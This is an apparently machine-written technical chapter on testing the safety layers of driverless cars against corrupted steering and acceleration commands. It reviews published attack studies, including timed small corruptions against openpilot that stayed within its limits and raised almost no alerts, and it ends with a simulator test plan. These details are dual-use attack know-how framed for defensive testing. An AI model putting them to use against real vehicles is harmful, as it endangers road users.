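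## Testing containment with corrupted steering and acceleration commands

An actuator attack changes the steering or acceleration command itself, so it is the most direct test of a safety layer. Researchers have run several such tests, but their percentages are hard to compare because they corrupted the commands at different points and strengths and counted different failures. A test designer has to make these choices before the first run.

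### Setting up the test

Testers first choose where to inject the corrupted command, because every component after that point can correct it. In *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025), researchers tried to steer simulated cars out of their lanes with deceptive images. For two driving agents, they also overwrote the neural network's predicted direction with a constant left turn. The cars stayed in their lanes because fixed rules after the network produced the final steering command. Corrupting commands between the policy and the safety layer tests that layer, while corrupting them after it tests the limits in the steering unit and the separate braking path, so the two tests need separate results.

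The size of the corruption should be given in physical units, such as metres per second squared of sideways acceleration, because the same percentage of the steering range has a different effect at every speed.

The length of the attack can also decide the result. A gentle stop from 100 km/h takes about seven seconds, so a safety layer could get through a five-second attack without having to bring the car to a stop. Some runs should therefore continue the attack until the car has stopped, and others should use repeated short bursts to test whether the layer gives control back too early.

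Testing needs to corrupt commands at random moments, to imitate a fault, and at chosen moments, to imitate an attacker who waits for a lorry to be alongside. *AD$^2$* (2026) found that even intermittent corruption, with false camera data only twice a second, could destabilise a car that received 20 commands a second.

The next step is to run every scene without an attack. One driving agent in *AD$^2$*, which had a built-in safety controller, completed only 74 percent of its route in normal conditions because it drove slowly, stopped needlessly, and ran out of time. Without these baseline runs, testers would have blamed the attack for the unfinished routes.

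Testers then run the same policy through the same scenes and attacks with the safety layer on and off. The runs with the layer off also confirm that the attack is strong enough to cause failures. Pairing the runs makes the comparison more sensitive. Suppose that, out of 100 scenes, the layer prevents a failure in 20 and causes a failure in 2. If the layer made no difference, a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about once in 8,000 such tests.

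Testers grade every run on the outcome scale, from a kept margin to a collision, and record its time to hazard. Steering error alone is not enough to grade a run, because the car's motion can absorb an error or let it build up. The University of Waterloo thesis *Adversarial Robustness of Modular Autonomous Driving Agents for Lane Keeping* therefore analyses steering error separately from the attack success rate and time to failure in complete simulated drives.

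Finally, testers report how uncertain the results are. If 34 of 100 runs fail, the 95 percent confidence interval for the failure rate is about 25 to 44 percent. If none of *n* runs fails, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, or 1 percent for 300 runs. These estimates apply only to attacks drawn at random. If a program searches for the worst attack, testers should report how many attacks it tried and the worst outcome it found. They should also train the policy several times, since two training runs of the same design can produce cars that drive differently.

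### RAIL under attack

Wasif and colleagues corrupted steering and acceleration commands to test whether RAIL can contain lane departures and near misses. RAIL blends the policy's commands with more cautious ones as its risk score rises. The attack added a constant error of up to 50 percent of full scale to either the steering or the acceleration for five seconds in every 30. The simulator randomly chose when to start, which command to corrupt and in which direction. The error entered after the policy but before the safety layer. Each run lasted at most 100 seconds, so it had at most three or four bursts.

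In the LiDAR test, false readings showed a solid object four metres ahead, also for five seconds in every 30. The object shifted by up to half a metre to either side.

The next table compares RAIL with three other learned systems. PPO is a standard reinforcement-learning method, while HACO and HAIM-DRL learn with help from a human who can step in. The takeover rate is the share of attacked runs in which a human took control, and the attack success rate is the share that ended with the car in a collision or off the road.

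| Attack | System | Success without attack | Success under attack | Human takeover | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupted commands | PPO | 0.67 | 0.23 | 0.85 | 0.62 |
| Corrupted commands | HACO | 0.83 | 0.58 | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| Corrupted commands | HAIM-DRL | 0.85 | 0.62 | 0.74 | 0.65 |
| Corrupted commands | RAIL | 0.85 | 0.68 | 0.37 | 0.34 |
| False LiDAR data | PPO | 0.67 | 0.49 | 0.21 | 0.23 |
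| False LiDAR data | HACO | 0.83 | 0.74 | 0.24 | 0.29 |
| False LiDAR data | HAIM-DRL | 0.85 | 0.77 | 0.17 | 0.20 |
| False LiDAR data | RAIL | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.03 | 0.11 |

RAIL has the best figures under both attacks. Corrupted commands lowered its success rate by 17 percentage points, compared with 23 for HAIM-DRL, the strongest alternative. That difference is small for an experiment of this size. Over five training runs, the success rate without an attack had a standard deviation of 7 points for RAIL and 3 for HAIM-DRL. If it varied as much under attack, the 6-point gap between the two would be less than twice its standard error and could be due to chance. Wasif and colleagues report neither error margins nor the number of test runs for the attacks.

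The gap in human takeovers is much larger and more informative. RAIL needed a human in 37 percent of attacked runs, so it completed between 31 and 63 percent without help, depending on how many takeovers happened in successful runs. HAIM-DRL needed one in 74 percent, so it completed at most 26 percent without help. Even RAIL's minimum is therefore higher than HAIM-DRL's maximum, provided the success and takeover rates refer to the same runs. But even 63 percent would be far too low for a driverless car.

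The attack success rates are harder to interpret. A run can't both reach the goal safely and end in a collision or off the road, so the success rate and the attack success rate should add up to no more than 1. Under corrupted commands, they add up to 1.33 for HACO, 1.27 for HAIM-DRL and 1.02 for RAIL, so the rates as defined can't share a denominator. Perhaps the success rate covers all runs and the attack success rate covers only those in which a burst occurred. But then at most 56 percent of HACO's runs could have contained an attack, compared with up to 94 percent of RAIL's, and the comparison between the methods would be uneven.

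Wasif and colleagues also define a successful attack in another way, as a collision or road departure within three seconds after a burst. If the car hit something four seconds after a burst, the run would fail, but the attack might not count as successful. The claim that RAIL nearly halves attack success will remain uncertain until someone recounts the runs under one definition.

### What the RAIL test leaves open

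The policy worked correctly throughout. If the attack added half of full-scale steering to the right, the policy could respond to the drift by steering half of full scale to the left, which would cancel the error and leave some steering to spare. This probably helped HAIM-DRL complete more than half its runs without RAIL's shields. An attacker who had replaced the policy would command full steering towards the lane line and wouldn't correct the drift.

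The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of the shields, because RAIL's policy learned to drive with them active, while the other systems learned in other ways. Measuring how much of the improvement comes from the shields would require running RAIL's policy under the same attack with the shields off.

Although the aim was to contain lane departures and near misses, Wasif and colleagues did not report either separately under attack. Their attack success rate counts only the two worst grades, leaving the road and hitting something. A car that crossed into the next lane, missed a van by 20 centimetres and drove on to its goal would count as a successful run. Lane departures must have been common, because even without an attack RAIL averaged 0.75 safety violations per run, yet 85 percent of those runs succeeded.

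The results also combine steering and acceleration attacks. If the random choice of channel produced equal numbers of each, a system that failed against every steering attack but withstood every acceleration attack would have an attack success rate of 0.5.

The tests with false LiDAR data don't measure needless braking. From 22.8 km/h, RAIL's average speed, a car braking at 4 metres per second squared stops in 1.6 seconds and could then stand still for the rest of the burst. A low collision rate doesn't show that such stops are harmless, because the other cars in the simulator follow a model that keeps a safe distance and are less likely than a distracted human driver to hit a car that stops suddenly.

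### The same bias at higher speeds

The low speed made the steering attack fairly mild. Half of full scale is 0.175 radians, or about 10 degrees. The next table shows the sideways acceleration this angle would require, calculated as *V*²*δ*/*L* with 2.7 metres between the axles. The last column gives the steering error that would reach the limit of 3 metres per second squared in UN Regulation No. 79.

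| Speed | Sideways acceleration from a 50% error | Error that gives 3 m/s² |
|---|---|---|
| 22.8 km/h | 2.6 m/s² | 58% of full scale |
| 58 km/h | 17 m/s² | 9% |
| 100 km/h | 50 m/s² | 3% |

At RAIL's average speed, even the strongest steering error stays below the regulation's limit. It is still dangerous, because a car 0.8 metres from the line would reach it in about 0.8 seconds without correction. At 58 km/h, the same error requires more grip than ordinary tyres have on a dry road, and at 100 km/h, it requires about five times the available grip.

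RAIL's results therefore can't predict its performance on a motorway. Repeating the test there with the same percentage of steering error would reveal little, because the car would slide almost at once. A more useful motorway test would start with errors of 1 to 3 percent, which look like ordinary steering but still push the car out of its lane.

The acceleration attack scales differently. If the positive half of the scale runs evenly from zero to 2.5 metres per second squared, a 50 percent error adds at most 1.25 metres per second squared. Over five seconds, that maximum error would raise the speed by 6.3 metres per second, which would double RAIL's average speed but add less than a quarter to a car's motorway speed.

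Wasif and colleagues did not repeat the attacks in CARLA, their second simulator. Without an attack, RAIL succeeded there in 41 percent of runs, after far less training than in MetaDrive. It had 12.38 violations per run, slightly more than HAIM-DRL's 11.25.

### Timing and small commands: openpilot in 2022

RAIL's attack was random and often large. *Strategic Safety-Critical Attacks Against an Advanced Driver Assistance System* (Zhou, Schmedding and colleagues, 2022) reports tests of smaller, better-timed corruption on openpilot 0.8.9 in CARLA. The car travelled at 60 miles per hour (97 km/h) towards a slower vehicle, with a simulated driver ready to step in. The study predates openpilot's current driving model.

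The corrupted commands always stayed within openpilot's limits. A hazard meant following too closely, stopping for no reason or leaving the lane, and an accident meant a collision.

| Timing of the corruption | Runs | Hazards | Accidents | Average time to hazard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random start, random length of 0.5 to 2.5 s | 14,400 | 39.8% | 22.9% | 1.61 s |
| Random start, fixed length of 2.5 s | 1,440 | 53.5% | 35.8% | 1.49 s |
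| Chosen start, random length of 0.5 to 2.5 s | 1,440 | 26.9% | 23.1% | 1.92 s |
| Chosen start and length | 1,440 | 83.4% | 44.5% | 2.43 s |

Well-timed corruption caused hazards more than twice as often as fully random corruption. Many attacks in the third row failed despite starting at a good moment, because they ended too soon. In one example with corrupted acceleration, the attack had to begin in a critical period and last at least 1.5 seconds to cause a hazard. Containment tests should therefore vary the start time and duration together.

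The attacks in the last row also used smaller corruptions, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of timing. With the last row's timing but the larger corruptions of the other rows, 76.6 percent of runs ended in a hazard. The smaller corruptions caused more hazards but fewer accidents, which fell from 55 to 44.5 percent of runs. They also gave the simulated driver less to notice. Only 0.3 percent of the runs raised an alert, and openpilot's forward-collision warning never went off.

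The next table divides the best-timed attacks by the command they changed, with 240 runs in each row.

| Corrupted command | Hazards | Accidents | Average time to hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceleration | 66.7% | 66.7% | 5.03 s |
| Braking | 96.2% | 0% | 2.77 s |
| Steering to the left | 37.5% | 0.4% | 1.33 s |
| Steering to the right | 100% | 100% | 1.39 s |
| Acceleration and steering | 100% | 100% | 1.47 s |
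| Braking and steering | 100% | 0% | 2.77 s |

Corrupted steering commands left the least time to react. With the larger corruptions included, the average time to hazard was between 1.11 and 1.63 seconds, whether steering was corrupted alone or together with acceleration. The simulated driver reacted after 2.5 seconds and prevented none of these hazards. These short times agree with the earlier calculation that a car at openpilot's steering limit reaches the lane line in about 0.85 seconds.

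The results for left and right differ so much because the car started close to a guardrail on its right, on a road that curved left. Testing only pushes to the left would have shown one accident in 240 runs, while the same test to the right produced 240 accidents.

The braking attacks caused many hazards but no accidents, probably because the four scenarios varied only the vehicle ahead and nothing was likely to hit the car from behind. Testers who counted only collisions would have rated them harmless.

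The simulated driver prevented the original hazard in 200 of 240 runs with larger acceleration errors. But new hazards followed in 160 runs, for example because the car stopped in the middle of the lane. When the corruptions stayed within the tighter limits, the driver prevented only one hazard in 1,440 runs.

That last figure probably understates what a real driver could do. The simulated driver reacted to alerts, commands beyond set limits, and excess speed, but not to the car's position in the lane. A real driver could see the car drifting or the gap closing, and five seconds might be enough to brake. Steering hazards would still happen too quickly for most drivers to react in time.

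Even without an attack, the car crossed lane lines an average of 0.46 times per second, or about 23 times in a 50-second run. These runs had no hazards or accidents by the study's definitions. The rate rose to 0.66 under the best-timed attacks and to 1.03 under the fully random ones, even though the random attacks caused less than half as many hazards. Counting line crossings is therefore a poor way to compare attacks unless testers also record how far the car went over the line, how long it stayed there and what was in the next lane.

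Zhou and colleagues simulated openpilot without the checks that run on its separate board. They kept the smaller corruptions within the board's limits, so in a real car those commands should have passed the checks, and fixed limits alone would not have contained them.

### Brief steering attacks on three designs

Wu and colleagues compared how brief steering attacks affected a modular agent, an end-to-end agent and a "feature-fused" agent. The feature-fused agent used a learned policy like the end-to-end one, but instead of camera images it received eight values from a modular system, such as the car's speed and its angle to the planned path. Each agent had to overtake six slower vehicles on a motorway. When not attacked, all three did this without a collision in 30 test runs.

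The best design depended on the strength of the attack. The modular agent followed its path accurately under weak attacks but was highly vulnerable to strong ones. The end-to-end agent was less precise in normal driving and under weak attacks but coped better with strong ones. The feature-fused agent was stable up to a threshold and then got worse quickly. A test at only one attack strength could therefore favour any of the three, depending on the strength chosen.

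For the end-to-end agent, the change came when the attacker's largest permitted push rose from 0.25 to 0.75, on a scale where the policy's steering adjustment can't exceed 1. The steering rule helps explain this because it gives the adjustment and the push equal weight. Cancelling a push of 0.25 leaves the policy three quarters of its range for driving, but cancelling a push of 1 uses the whole range, so the policy can't also steer around the vehicle alongside. At that strength, which caused the 84 percent drop in driving score, the agent usually hit the first vehicle it tried to overtake.

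These attacks left very little time to react. In an earlier version of the experiment, described in *Susceptibility of Autonomous Driving Agents to Learning-Based Action-Space Attacks*, Wu, Zhou and colleagues measured the time from the start of a successful attack to the collision. It averaged 0.87 seconds for the end-to-end agent, with a minimum of 0.3, and 1.14 seconds for the modular agent, with a minimum of 0.9. The fastest human reaction time they cite, 1.25 seconds, is longer than both averages.

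The attacks were also much stronger than a safety layer should allow. In the earlier experiment, the maximum steering angle was 70 degrees, and the strongest attack could change the steering command by a tenth of its range in each step. Unless the simulator reduces steering at speed, one step would turn the wheels by seven degrees. At 16 metres per second, turning that sharply would require about 12 metres per second squared of sideways acceleration, more than ordinary tyres can deliver. A hard limit after the injection point would have blocked most of that change. The study therefore shows how the three designs behave without such a limit and is a useful baseline for testing them with one.

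As a defence, Wu and colleagues built a path correction system around the modular agent. When the car's motion differs too much from a simple model's prediction, a detector switches on a policy, trained under attack, that adds a correction to the agent's normal steering. When there is no alarm, the normal controller does all the steering, which preserves its accuracy in ordinary driving.

The system reduced the deviation from the planned path by up to 78 percent. That would reduce a deviation of 2 metres to 0.44 metres, which fits within the 0.8 metres of space on each side of a car in a typical lane. A deviation of 4 metres would still be 0.88 metres, and the car would cross the line. The percentage therefore doesn't show whether the failure was contained, so testers need the largest deviation in each run.

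Unlike a filter on the policy's output, this defence responds to the car's actual motion, so it could counter a push that enters further along the control channel. It works only if the attacker adds a limited push. If the attacker can replace the whole command, the correction never reaches the wheels. The detector also has to flag the attack within a fraction of a second.

### Training the policy against rare attacks

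A designer can also train the policy under attack. In the earlier experiments, Wu and colleagues first retrained the end-to-end agent with simulated steering attacks. The retrained agent drove better under attack but worse without one. They then added a second part to the network to handle attacks and kept the original for normal driving. This stopped the agent from forgetting how to drive normally, but it still needed advance knowledge of the attacker's strategy.

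In *Sparse Threats, Focused Defense*, Wei, Fan and colleagues (2026) alternated between training a driving policy and training an attacker. The attacker could act in at most five of the 30 steps of a run, so it had to learn which steps to attack. It changed the policy's observations, not its commands.

The training method stored attacked and normal driving separately and drew half of each training batch from each set, so that the policy would learn enough from the few attacked moments. It also penalised the policy if false observations changed its response too much. The task was an unprotected left turn in SUMO, a traffic simulator, and the policy controlled only acceleration.

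The next table gives collision rates for the new policy and three others. PPO is the method in the RAIL comparison. SAC-Lag trains with a safety constraint, and DARRL trains under continuous attacks. The attack size is the largest change the attacker could make to each observed value.

| Size of false observations | New policy | PPO | SAC-Lag | DARRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0% | 0% | 3.7% | 18.3% |
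| 0.03 | 3.7% | 82.2% | 31.8% | 51.8% |
| 0.05 | 4.4% | 87.3% | 50.5% | 57.8% |
| 0.07 | 38.7% | 90.0% | 61.3% | 65.2% |

The new policy was far more robust than the others, and its results varied little between training runs. PPO's collision rate was zero without an attack but more than 80 percent under the weakest one, so good ordinary driving was almost no indication of robustness. The policy trained under continuous attacks drove poorly even in normal conditions. Wei and colleagues attribute such results to too little clean driving during training.

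The improvement came with a lower average speed when there was no attack: 11 metres per second, compared with 13 for PPO. The new policy's collision rate also jumped from 4.4 to 38.7 percent when the size of the false observations rose from 0.05 to 0.07, which a designer who tested only up to 0.05 would not have found.

Robust training usefully supplements a safety layer by reducing how often the layer has to step in. It can't replace the layer, because it doesn't protect against an attacker who changes commands after they leave the policy or replaces the policy itself.

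### A worked test plan

The following plan tests the safety layer of a driverless car. It uses the earlier criterion for a single steering attack, with the braking and distance limits recalculated for each speed. The numbers are illustrative.

The tests run in a simulator at 8, 16 and 28 metres per second (29, 58 and 101 km/h). The tyres can deliver a total of 8, 4 or 1 metre per second squared, for a dry road, heavy rain and ice. At each speed and grip level, the car drives through four situations:

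- a straight road with a vehicle alongside and another two seconds behind;
- a bend that uses a third of the available grip, with a vehicle in the outer lane;
- an overtaking manoeuvre;
- a vehicle ahead that brakes while another follows close behind.

This gives 36 combinations. Testers run each one under four conditions, with the safety layer on and off.

| Condition | What happens to the commands | What the runs can reveal |
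|---|---|---|
| No attack | Nothing | Needless braking or steering by the layer |
| Random bursts | An error of random size, direction and length, on steering, acceleration or both | How the layer copes with faults |
| Timed attack | A search program chooses the moment, size, direction and length of an error added to a working policy's commands | Weaknesses that random bursts rarely reach |
| Hostile policy | A policy trained to cause a near miss or worse replaces the original for the whole run | Whether the layer can contain any sequence of commands |

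The errors in the second and third rows enter between the policy and the layer and can span the full range of commands. Smaller errors need separate runs because a large error may trigger an alarm that a small one would not. At each speed, testers can repeat the random bursts with errors that produce sideways accelerations of 0.5, 1 and 3 metres per second squared.

With 300 runs per condition, the main plan needs 86,400 runs (36 × 4 × 2 × 300). If each run lasts a minute, that is 1,440 hours of simulated driving, which 50 simulators running in real time would finish in about 29 hours.

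The timed attack and the hostile policy need extra time for the search, which must run with the safety layer switched on because an attack that works best on an unprotected car may be easy for the layer to stop. In Wu and colleagues' experiments, the camera-guided attacker learned its strategy in about 60,000 steps, less than two hours of simulated driving, so it is practical to repeat the search after every change to the layer. Testers should also give the hostile policy the layer's rules and thresholds, since an attacker may obtain the software.

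The layer can't pass some combinations by steering alone. On ice, a car travelling at 28 metres per second needs 392 metres to stop, so the layer should slow the car before any attack begins. The simulation allows time for this, and testers record the speed the layer sets. They count it against the layer if the car stays at 28 metres per second.

Testers also need a smaller set of runs for problems these four conditions leave out. According to *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026), even modest delays can destabilise a car's control loop, so the plan includes commands that arrive 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5 seconds late and commands that never arrive. In another set, the attacker changes the steering command after it leaves the safety layer. The layer may then be unable to keep the car in its lane, so the criterion has to specify a different result in advance.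 For example, it could require the layer to detect within 0.2 seconds that the car isn't following its commands, and then stop the car through the separate braking path.

Each combination of speed, grip and situation has its own results. In one combination, for example, the car might keep its margin in 281 of the 300 runs under random bursts, touch the line and return in 17, and have a near miss in two, with no road departures or collisions. The estimated near-miss rate would then be 0.7 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.1 to 2.4 percent. The rate of road departures and collisions could still be as high as 1 percent. The worst run determines the verdict, so the layer fails in this combination, and the designers should replay the two near misses to find the cause.

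Before relying on the simulator, engineers repeat a sample of the runs on a closed track, with soft targets in place of other vehicles and an independent brake that the test commands can't affect. They start at low speed and compare the car's path with the simulated one. If the real car drifts 0.2 metres further than the simulated car under the same corrupted command, any simulated run with less than 0.2 metres to spare no longer counts as a pass.
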